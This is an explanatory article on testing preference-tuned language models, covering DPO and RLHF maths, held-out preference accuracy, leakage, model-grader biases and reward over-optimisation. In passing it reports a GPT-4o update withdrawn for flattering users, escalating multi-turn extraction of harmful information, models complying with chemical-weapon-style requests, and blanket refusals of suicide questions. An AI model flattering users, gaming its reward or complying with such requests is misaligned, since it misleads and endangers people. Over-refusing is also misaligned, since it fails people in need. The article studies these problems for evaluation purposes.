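# Testing a preference-tuned language model before release: held-out preferences, regression checks, capability checks and red-team review

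## What has to be tested after a model is tuned on preferences?

Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training in which developers train the model to produce responses that people, or other models standing in for people, prefer. Much of the manner of chat assistants such as ChatGPT comes from this stage. Preferences are only a measurable proxy for what developers want from the model in use, so developers test the tuned model before release for faults that these preferences don't reflect.

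### How preference tuning works

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. It learns a great deal from this text, including errors. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model that imitated the text faithfully would assert the misconception in roughly half of its answers on the subject. A good assistant should know about the misconception but not assert it that often.

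Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People write good responses to sample prompts, and the model trains to imitate them. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this step (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

People often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one, so developers then collect preferences. The model produces several responses to the same prompt, and a labeler ranks them. Ouyang's team showed labelers four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, but most comparisons went to a single labeler because of cost, so the dataset mostly doesn't show where labelers would have disagreed.

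From these pairs the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If the scores are equal, people are equally likely to choose either response. If A scores 0.85 higher, people would choose it about 70% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model so that the response people chose tends to score higher. Only differences between scores matter, so a high score means that a response is better than the alternatives to the same prompt, which may all be poor.

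The developer then tunes the language model itself, which at this stage goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Formally, training maximises the average of

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The subtracted term is a penalty for drifting away from that earlier model, and the number $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts here, none with a human label, so what the policy learned about human preferences at this step came through the reward model.

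Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. As Rafailov and colleagues show, the objective above has an exact solution: the best policy takes each response's original probability, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Turned round, this means that the reward equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for one prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss (the quantity that training drives down) in terms of the policy alone:

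$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the labeler chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer averages the loss over all pairs and trains the model on them directly. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning, but it depends just as heavily on the preference data.

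Commercial pipelines also use other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes scoring responses on whether they are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. The relative weights of these signals affect how the tuned model behaves.

### The goal, the preferences and the score

Suppose a man asks an assistant whether he should worry about chest tightness that starts when he climbs stairs and stops when he rests. Labelers with no medical training choose between a kind reassurance that it is probably a strained muscle and a warning that it could be his heart and he should see a doctor soon. Seven in ten choose the reassurance.

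The goal is for the man to get sound advice, but people preferred the unsound advice seven to three. Training raises the reward model's score, which is now about 0.85 higher for the reassuring answer. Tuning can then make the model give that answer almost every time, even though people were divided. If the two answers were equally likely at the start and $\beta$ is 0.1, the exact solution above makes the reassuring answer nearly 5,000 times as likely as the other. With $\beta$ at 1, the odds would be seven to three, matching the vote. The case is invented, but the arithmetic follows from the method.

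InstructGPT had gaps in the same places. Its labelers had not written the prompts they judged, so they had to guess what the user meant, and they worked from instructions the researchers wrote. The researchers also knew that their training target differed from their goal. During training they put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

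A tuned model's behaviour can also differ from what labelers were told to value. InstructGPT, asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their instructions to reward humility about uncertain matters. Labelers may have rewarded hedging in general, and the reward model learned that preference. OpenAI also found that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users can favour agreeable responses.

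The reward score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true goal, so it is subject to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: once people use a measure as a target, it stops being a good measure. Before tuning, high scores and good answers mostly go together. Tuning then raises the probability of whatever scores well, including responses that score well for bad reasons, and more of these appear the longer it runs. Over-optimisation means training on a proxy past the point where further gains in its score make results on the true goal worse.

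A low training loss is therefore no evidence that a model behaves well. The loss measures fit to the labelled pairs, and in the chest-pain case it falls as the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher. It can also fall because a model has memorised its data. When Ouyang's team shuffled all their comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. During the team's supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, held-out loss was already rising after one pass, yet further passes improved human ratings, and the team trained for sixteen.

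DPO's loss depends only on how likely the chosen response is relative to the rejected one. It falls when the chosen response becomes more likely, but it also falls when both become less likely and the rejected one drops by a larger factor. In that case, the probability they lose goes to other responses that no labeler compared with either of them.

### Four kinds of test

Developers need evidence from outside the training data, and four kinds of test supply most of it.

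Tests on held-out preferences show whether the model matches preferences it was not trained on. Testers keep back some comparisons and count how often the model ranks the preferred response higher (preference accuracy), or they ask judges to choose between the new model's responses and another model's (win rate). The choice of what to hold out matters. Ouyang and colleagues put each customer's prompts in either the training data or the test data, never both, and recruited extra labelers who had produced no training data. Those labelers preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers did. This rules out the possibility that the model merely learned the quirks of 40 contractors. But the test misses errors that most people share, so a model still passes if the new labelers also like the reassuring answer about chest pain.

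Behavioural regression suites show whether any behaviour has got worse. Testers run the same cases on the old and new versions and look for any that only the old version passes, which an average score can hide. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. The advantage disappeared without that instruction, and when told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. A team that tested only with the instruction to be respectful would have reported an improvement. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, say that teams without such a suite for their AI agents wait for complaints, fix one fault by hand and hope that nothing else has broken.

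Capability retention checks show whether tuning has made the model worse at anything it could do before. Labelers who rate everyday requests may never notice a decline in a skill such as translation. InstructGPT got worse at translating from French and at several reading and reasoning benchmarks. The researchers reversed much of this decline by mixing pre-training text back into the tuning.

Adversarial review, or red teaming, tests what a determined adversary can make the model do. Tests built from typical requests are a poor guide to this, because an adversary looks for unusual requests that work. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports the company's warning that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may still provide the information a few messages later. InstructGPT had a plainer weakness.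 Its developers thought that perhaps its greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

All these tests are also proxies. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a claim that a model is "safer than its predecessor" means that it "scored better on a set of evals [evaluations] someone built". *AI Safety Evaluations*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how evaluators narrow a broad concern to a particular outcome, and then to something they can measure. Each step leaves something out. For the chest-pain question, the concern might be bad medical advice, the outcome a patient who delays seeing a doctor, and the measure the share of urgent cases in which the model recommends prompt care.

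Refusal rates can be a badly misleading measure. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* explains that a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals. The same model would fail a person in crisis who needs a humane reply and directions to help. Grey and Segerie (2025) conclude in their review of the field, *Safety by Measurement*, that benchmarks often fail to predict how models behave once deployed. Tests still have one advantage over the reward score, because the model has not yet been trained to do well on them. Tests lose this advantage if their questions leak into the training data, or if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes.

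### The usual order before a release

OpenAI's May 2025 account of its process is a fair guide to the usual sequence. The company first runs offline evaluations, testing the candidate model on fixed datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Most held-out, regression and capability tests belong at this stage, since they need no live users and are easy to repeat. Experienced staff then talk to the model to catch problems the datasets do not cover. Safety evaluations follow, with internal and external red teaming for the most advanced models and for risky new products. The company runs an A/B test only after the safety checks, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

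The A/B test uses real requests, which no dataset fully reproduces. But it mostly measures what users like, so it has the same weakness as the training signal. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in both the offline evaluations and the A/B test, but the company withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Business Standard reports that by November 2026 developers were building evaluations to run throughout development, partly because models now carry out long tasks with tools, where a fault may not show in a single reply.

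### Testing the model and testing the product

A chat application usually combines a model with the developer's standing instructions and other software. Released Claude models, for instance, ship with classifiers that screen what users send in, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, which are looser in Mythos, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. A red team could get quite different results from the two even though their tuning is the same.

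Testers have to state whether they tested the model alone or the model with its safeguards. In its guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI separates claims about what a system can do from claims that its safeguards withstand attack. For claims about safeguards, it expects a description of the safeguards in place. Developers also run some evaluations with the safeguards switched off to see how the model behaves.

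Outsiders can seldom test a model without its safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should publish results from both before and after they apply safeguards. FAR.AI's researchers had no access to unprotected models, so they estimated dangerous knowledge from chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger the filters. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, both from 2024, answered 70–75% correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them.

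A refusal in a test like this may occur because the tuning worked, because the model doesn't know the answer, or because a classifier blocked the answer. The last case is the difficult one for someone checking the tuning, because the classifier can hide a fault that reappears when the developer releases the same model with looser safeguards.

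## What does accuracy on held-out preferences measure?

Preference accuracy is one of the easiest tests to run after tuning, because the responses and labels already exist and the model only has to rank each held-out pair.

### Scoring a ranking

The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two rewards into a probability, $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, that people prefer A to B. Accuracy uses only the sign of that difference. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define it over a held-out set $S$ as

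$$\text{acc}(r) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l) \in S} \left( \mathbb{1}[r(x, y_w) > r(x, y_l)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{1}[r(x, y_w) = r(x, y_l)] \right)$$

A pair scores 1 if the preferred response $y_w$ gets the higher reward, 0 if the rejected response $y_l$ does, and 0.5 if they tie. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on average.

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, not by how much, so it can't detect overconfidence. On the chest-pain question, seven in ten labelers chose the reassuring answer. A reward model that scores that answer 0.85 higher predicts this split correctly, while one that scores it 8.5 higher predicts a nearly unanimous vote. Both get 70% accuracy on those votes. Held-out loss would distinguish the two models, which matters because tuning responds to the size of rewards as well as their order.

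For a policy tuned with DPO, testers can compute accuracy from the implicit reward that Rafailov and colleagues derived, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This accuracy is the share of pairs in which tuning raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A pair can therefore count as correct even if the tuned policy is still more likely to write the rejected response. This happens if, for example, the rejected response was 20 times as likely as the preferred one before tuning and is 5 times as likely afterwards.

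In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Chen, Malladi and colleagues instead measured the policy's own ranking, meaning which of the two responses it was more likely to write. Open models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on several common datasets. Length explains part of this. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long responses are less likely, but people usually prefer the longer one. On one dataset, four tuned models scored 40–42% on raw probabilities, worse than guessing, and 53–54% after a correction for length. The researchers calculated that perfect training on accurate preference data would have taken most of these four models above 95%, at the middle of the range of $\beta$ they considered.

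They also followed a 2.8-billion-parameter model through DPO training. When its validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model had initially ranked in the wrong order. Correcting a pair can require a very low loss. If the reference model favours the rejected response by a log-ratio of $c$, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair falls to $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. Every pair starts at a loss of 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, if the rejected response was 20 times as likely as the preferred one ($c \approx 3$), the loss has to fall only to 0.55, which is easy to reach. If $c$ is 50, it has to fall below 0.007. These were small models by today's standards, but a reported "accuracy" for a DPO model still needs a note of which ranking it refers to.

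### What to hold out

Testers can hold out individual pairs from a preference dataset, or all the pairs that share a prompt, topic or labeler. The choice changes what the accuracy score means.

Holding out random pairs is the weakest option because it splits pairs from the same labeler's ranking between the training and test sets. If the training set includes the judgements that A beats B and B beats C, a reward model that has memorised those responses can rank A above C without having learned anything that applies to new prompts.

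Holding out whole prompts keeps all comparisons for the same prompt on one side of the split. But business users often send one template thousands of times with a few words changed, and splitting by prompt alone would put near-copies in both the training and held-out sets. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also separated customers, took at most 200 prompts from each, and removed prompts that shared a long opening with another.

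Holding out topics tests whether the preferences carry over to a different kind of task. Razin and colleagues trained ordinary reward models and DPO-style implicit ones on a general chat dataset, starting from the same six language models. The ordinary reward models did better on held-out chat responses. The implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were not the focus of the training set. A developer comparing the two methods would therefore choose differently depending on what the test held out.

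The last option is to hold out labelers. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the unseen group, against 72.4% on the labelers the models were trained on. The small drop suggests that little of what the reward models learned was specific to individual labelers. But all five groups had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions. The team also recruited extra labelers for testing without screening them, and these labelers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, somewhat more than the original labelers did. However, they compared the outputs of finished models, and the accuracy figures don't include their preferences.

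### Leakage

A careful split still fails if the training data contains near-copies of the test prompts. Developers usually check for them by searching for shared n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words or tokens. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the developers of the open model Tülu 3 used runs of eight and found that popular training sets overlapped with popular tests. For example, UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contained prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

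Preference data made by models can have the same problem. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that 5,402 prompts in its training set matched prompts in RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Scores rose after retraining with only 445 matches left, so overlap doesn't always inflate a result. Perhaps the removed pairs were poor training data.

N-gram searches find copied test items but miss reworded ones. The report on the open model family *K2-Horizon* (2026) acknowledges that its scan cannot find paraphrased or translated test items. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that fragments of solutions and synthetic data can also carry answers into training after a developer has deleted the original questions. Rewording is a bigger problem with everyday requests, since thousands of people ask about tightness in the chest in different words.

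Responses can also leak from the training set into the test set, even when every test prompt is new. Razin and colleagues wrote four replies that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained reward models to rank agreement higher. Ordinary and implicit reward models both scored 100% on held-out prompts that reused those eight replies. On paraphrased replies, the ordinary models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones fell to about 2%. The implicit models had learned the particular wording, which the usual held-out test could not detect because it reused the training replies.

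A similar fault arises when a developer takes all the preferred responses from a large model and all the rejected ones from a small model. The reward model may learn to recognise the large model's style. It will then score well on held-out pairs from the same two sources, and the fault will appear only when it has to rank two responses by the same model, as it does during tuning. A developer can test for this by holding out a source of responses.

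### The limits that labels and sample size set

Labelers make mistakes, and a reward model that ranked every pair correctly would lose a point each time. Suppose two labelers agree 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's did. Suppose also that every pair has a right answer, and that each labeler finds it with probability $p$, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

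$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73, \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2(0.73) - 1}}{2} \approx 0.84$$

Each labeler is right about 84% of the time, so even a perfect ranker would score only about 84% when each comparison is labeled once. By this estimate, InstructGPT's reward model, which scored 72.4%, could have improved by about 12 points.

The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which is unlikely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. At the other extreme, labelers might be unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the remaining 54%. They would still agree 73% of the time, but nobody could predict labels on the evenly split pairs better than chance, so the best possible accuracy would also be 73%. InstructGPT's reward model would then be close to that limit. Testers can't tell from the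 agreement rate alone which case is closer to the truth. They need several labels on each pair, which some public datasets provide. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four of these datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer3, to estimate how divided people are on each pair.

The calculation also fails when labelers share a misconception, because they agree more often and the calculated ceiling rises even though the labels are worse. On the chest-pain question, a cardiologist who ranked the two answers correctly would agree with 30% of the labels.

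Random noise in preference labels lowers a reward model's test score more than it harms what the model learns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Bradley-Terry simulation of human inconsistency reversed 33.6% of 300,000 artificial comparisons. A perfect ranker would score only about 66% against such labels. Yet training followed much the same trend as it did with clean labels, though the fit was slightly looser, and the researchers suspect that the noise averages out given enough comparisons. A reward model can therefore be more accurate than the labels it is tested on.

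The score also depends on which pairs happen to be sampled. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent pairs is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 75% accuracy on 1,000 pairs this is 1.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±2.7 points. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point takes about 7,200 pairs. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well reward models match individual users' wishes, reports intervals of roughly ±3 points on sets of 767 to 1,074 pairs, so differences of a point or two between the models it tests mean little.

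Pairs that share a prompt aren't independent. A thousand pairs could come from 28 prompts with nine responses each, which would contain far less information than pairs from a thousand prompts. In that case the tester should estimate the error by resampling whole prompts. The interval applies to one model at a time. When two models are tested on the same pairs, the uncertainty in the difference between them is usually smaller than the separate intervals suggest.

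### Judging what the policy writes

Preference accuracy measures how well a model ranks responses that somebody else has already written. Users only see what the model itself writes, and a model that ranks responses very well can still be useless at writing them. Razin and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters to rank Hamiltonian cycles above other routes. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, but when it had to generate routes itself, it got none right, even for the networks it had trained on.

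Win rates test the model's writing directly. The tester runs the new model and a comparison model on the same held-out prompts, hides which model wrote each response, and asks judges to choose between them. The win rate is the new model's wins plus half the ties, divided by the number of prompts. Chen and colleagues found that win rate and the policy's ranking accuracy rose together early in DPO training but later moved in opposite directions, so neither measure can replace the other.

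A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the model was compared with. Ouyang and colleagues reported that labelers preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but the figure fell to 71% when the team gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions. The test prompts might also have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because customers had written them for InstructGPT models. The results barely changed when the team repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

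A win rate also doesn't measure how much better a model's responses are. If judges always notice which response is better, a model that is slightly better on every prompt wins 100% of the time, while one that is much better on half the prompts and slightly worse on the rest wins 50%.

Tests with few comparisons can miss real preferences. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) estimates that a blind test needs about 60 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 70%, about 100 pairs for 65% and about 300 for 60%. The textbook approximation gives lower numbers, about 47, 85 and 194. By either estimate, Qian's own tests with a human rater, which used 16 to 24 pairs, could detect only overwhelming preferences, as Qian acknowledges.

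### When a model does the grading

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model to grade responses. Model graders have their own biases, the best known of which involve the order of the responses, their length and how closely they resemble the grader's own style.

A grader may favour whichever response comes first. Ma and colleagues randomise the order so that, on average, this bias helps neither model. Qian has the grader judge every pair twice, with the order swapped, and counts a disagreement as a tie. Swapping takes twice as many judgments, but it can reveal a bias that shuffling hides. If a grader always chose the first response, shuffling would produce a 50% win rate and the two models would look equal, whereas swapping would produce opposite verdicts on every pair. Qian's grader gave the same verdict in both orders only about 80% of the time,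 though some of the changes may have been random rather than due to order.

Length is harder to deal with. Researchers have often found that model graders favour longer answers. A common correction fits a logistic regression to the verdicts,

$$P(\text{new model wins}) = \sigma(a + b\,\Delta L)$$

where $\Delta L$ is how much longer the new model's response is, and reports $\sigma(a)$, the win rate to expect if the lengths were equal. Suppose a new model wins 60% of comparisons with answers about 100 words longer, and the regression finds that each extra word adds 0.004 to the log-odds of winning. The extra length then accounts for 0.4, and the log-odds of 60% are 0.405, so the corrected win rate is roughly 50%. The correction can go too far. If an answer about chest pain is longer because it includes the advice to see a doctor, the length comes with a real improvement, and the regression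 can't tell that from padding.

Qian's grader had the opposite preference, choosing the shorter response in 68% of the pairs on which its two verdicts agreed. When Qian used those verdicts to tune a small model to write Chinese essays, the median essay shrank to 75 characters, although the prompt asked for about 300. Training only on pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 30 characters did not solve the problem, because the colloquial style the grader favored also tends to be brief.

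A model grader's bias toward text like its own matters most when the grader and the policy come from the same model family. It's also a mistake to use one model both to label the training pairs and to grade the result, because the policy has been trained to produce what that model prefers. Qian's tuned model had an 83% win rate over the original on 24 held-out pairs, but the grader had also supplied the training labels, so the win rate is weak evidence that readers would prefer the tuned model's essays. A second grader from another developer would give a fairer comparison, and human graders would be fairer than either model.

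Before relying on a grader, testers should check it against human judgements. Qian first tested a grader on pairs with known answers, requiring at least 75% correct. It got 16 out of 16, which is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 80%. This kind of test detects a grader that can't do the job at all, but Qian acknowledges that the grader's agreement with human preferences remains unconfirmed.

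Ma and colleagues had far more data. Their grader, given a list of what each user wanted, favoured the same response as human raters in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. But the pairs were easy. On a five-point scale for meeting the user's wishes, people gave the preferred responses an average of nearly 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. Responses from two successive versions of a model will usually differ by much less, and a grader has to be validated on differences as small as those it will judge in use. The natural standard of comparison is how often people agree with one another on the same pairs. If two people agree 73% of the time, a grader that agrees with each of them 73% of the time is about as consistent with them as another person would be.

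### Whose preferences count?

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, as if everyone wanted the same thing. When people differ, the response that most people prefer may not have the highest average reward. Suppose 60% of users prefer A, with a reward difference of 2, and 40% prefer B, with a difference of 4. The average reward is higher for B, by 0.4. But if each person votes according to the Bradley-Terry formula, A wins about 54% of the votes. A population of identical users with a slight preference for A would produce the same 54%, so the votes alone can't distinguish the two cases. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that, with two or more types of user, no method can learn the ranking by average reward without information about who cast which vote.

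Personalized RewardBench tests how well reward models predict individual users' preferences. Ma and colleagues took 2,830 questions from different users on arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of points that the user wanted an answer to cover. For every question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. Reward models had to pick the response that followed the list, normally without seeing the list or anything else about the user. The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%, by Gemini-3-Flash itself. When given the list, the same model scored 98–99%.

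The researchers attribute the gap to reward models' inability to infer what a particular user wants. Yet the main test withheld the information needed to infer it, so any score above 50% had to come from something other than knowledge of the user. Some of the listed wishes are ones most people would share. Raters also found the rejected responses slightly less helpful in general, giving them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, against about 4.9 for the preferred ones. Style gave some clues too, since a simple classifier that saw only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" identified the preferred responses 61–65% of the time. But style probably wasn't the main clue for the reward models, because their accuracy changed by at most about 2 points when the researchers paraphrased every response.

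Giving the reward models users' past questions and posts made them less accurate. They did better when the researchers trained a separate model to turn this history into a list of likely wishes, and were often more accurate than with no user information. So the history was informative, but reward models trained on anonymous preferences could not use it in raw form. To report accuracy separately for different groups of users, developers have to record who made each judgement when they collect the labels, because anonymous votes can't be sorted by user afterwards.

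## Why can a model score well on held-out preferences and still get worse?

Tuning changes the policy but not the reward model or the held-out pairs, so the reward model's held-out accuracy stays the same even as the policy starts writing responses unlike any that labelers ranked. The accuracy score doesn't measure how well the reward model judges these new responses. Even for familiar responses, it reflects only which one gets the higher reward, not by how much. It also measures agreement with labels that may be wrong, and it becomes unreliable when developers check the same pairs repeatedly.

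### The policy moves away from the test

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge a model at every stage of tuning would cost too much. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Because they treated the gold score as the true goal, they could compare it with the proxy score throughout optimisation.

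They optimised in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy alone, generates n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far either method departs from the original policy, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's responses. This is the quantity that the penalty in ordinary tuning holds down. For best-of-n it has a simple formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

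$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the improvement wears off. Both are fitted to data and differ between the two methods.

If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, where it equals 1. The KL divergence there is 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 responses. At $d = 3$ the gain falls to 0.75, the same as at $d = 1$, so picking the top-scoring response out of roughly 22,000 gives no better answers than picking from six. These values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are invented, but the real curves had this shape. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results up to $n$ = 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000 and found that it still held. The proxy score kept rising while the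 gain fell, so a developer watching only that score would have seen steady progress.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to the reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses. For example, longer answers may always have been better in its training data, so it gives ever higher scores to answers longer than any in that data. The team had seen policies in other experiments produce very long answers where a short one was preferable. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has half the variance of the quality. Two-thirds of any gain in proxy score is then real, so quality would still rise, though more slowly than the score.

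Larger proxies and more data delayed the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but making four passes over the same data didn't. A larger policy started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Later work has extended these results to DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of directly tuned models, as judged by GPT-4. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for length during training changed the results but did not eliminate over-optimisation, and may have made it worse, so verbosity was not the only cause.

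Gao's team could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one. If response quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain from $M$ comparisons within a KL limit of $K$ can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. If one response in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data's ceiling by about 80%. If every response is relevant, the ceiling rises by less than 40%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain did grow roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, though, plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well.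 The researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool and did not train a policy, so the rule still needs a test in ordinary tuning.

The formula also suggests where to set a KL limit, one of the usual remedies. The limit should grow with $\log(pM)$, so doubling the data justifies raising it by only about 0.7. A developer can use this to adjust a limit that already works, but not to find one from scratch, because $p$ is an idealisation that nobody has measured. A limit chosen for one method also can't be reused for another, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty was no better than stopping earlier, because the gold score at a given distance from the original policy was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

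The other remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the policy's own current responses and retrain the reward model on them. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If every round follows the same curve, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

A single run peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where its gain is $\beta d$. Four rounds covering the same total distance would therefore multiply the gain by $1 + \log 4$, or about 2.4. Gao's team did not test this calculation, and it must break down at some point, because the predicted multiplier for $k$ rounds, $1 + \log k$, grows without limit.

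There is better evidence that fresh pairs, written by the policy being tuned, improve the test. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained one reward model on responses from a public dataset and another on the policy's own responses. The first ranked 76.2% of new pairs from the public dataset correctly, and the second 63.0%. On pairs that the policy had written, the first ranked 58.7% correctly and the second 66.0%. Anyone choosing between them by a conventional held-out test would have picked the wrong one for tuning this policy. But the policy's responses change as it trains, so even a fresh test set goes out of date.

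### A correct ranking can be a poor teacher

Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely when it scores better than the policy's other responses to the same prompt. If all the responses get nearly the same reward, the policy has little to learn from, even if the reward model ranks them correctly. Razin and colleagues measure these differences by reward variance, the variance of the rewards a reward model gives to one policy's responses to one prompt.

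A policy might answer the chest-pain question sometimes with a vague warning, sometimes with a clear one, and almost never with anything dangerous. A reward model could rank every possible answer correctly, yet score dangerous answers far below acceptable ones and the vague warning only slightly below the clear one. It would then do little to teach this policy to give the clear warning, though it would be very effective for training a worse policy that often gave dangerous answers.

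The researchers prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a set amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy.

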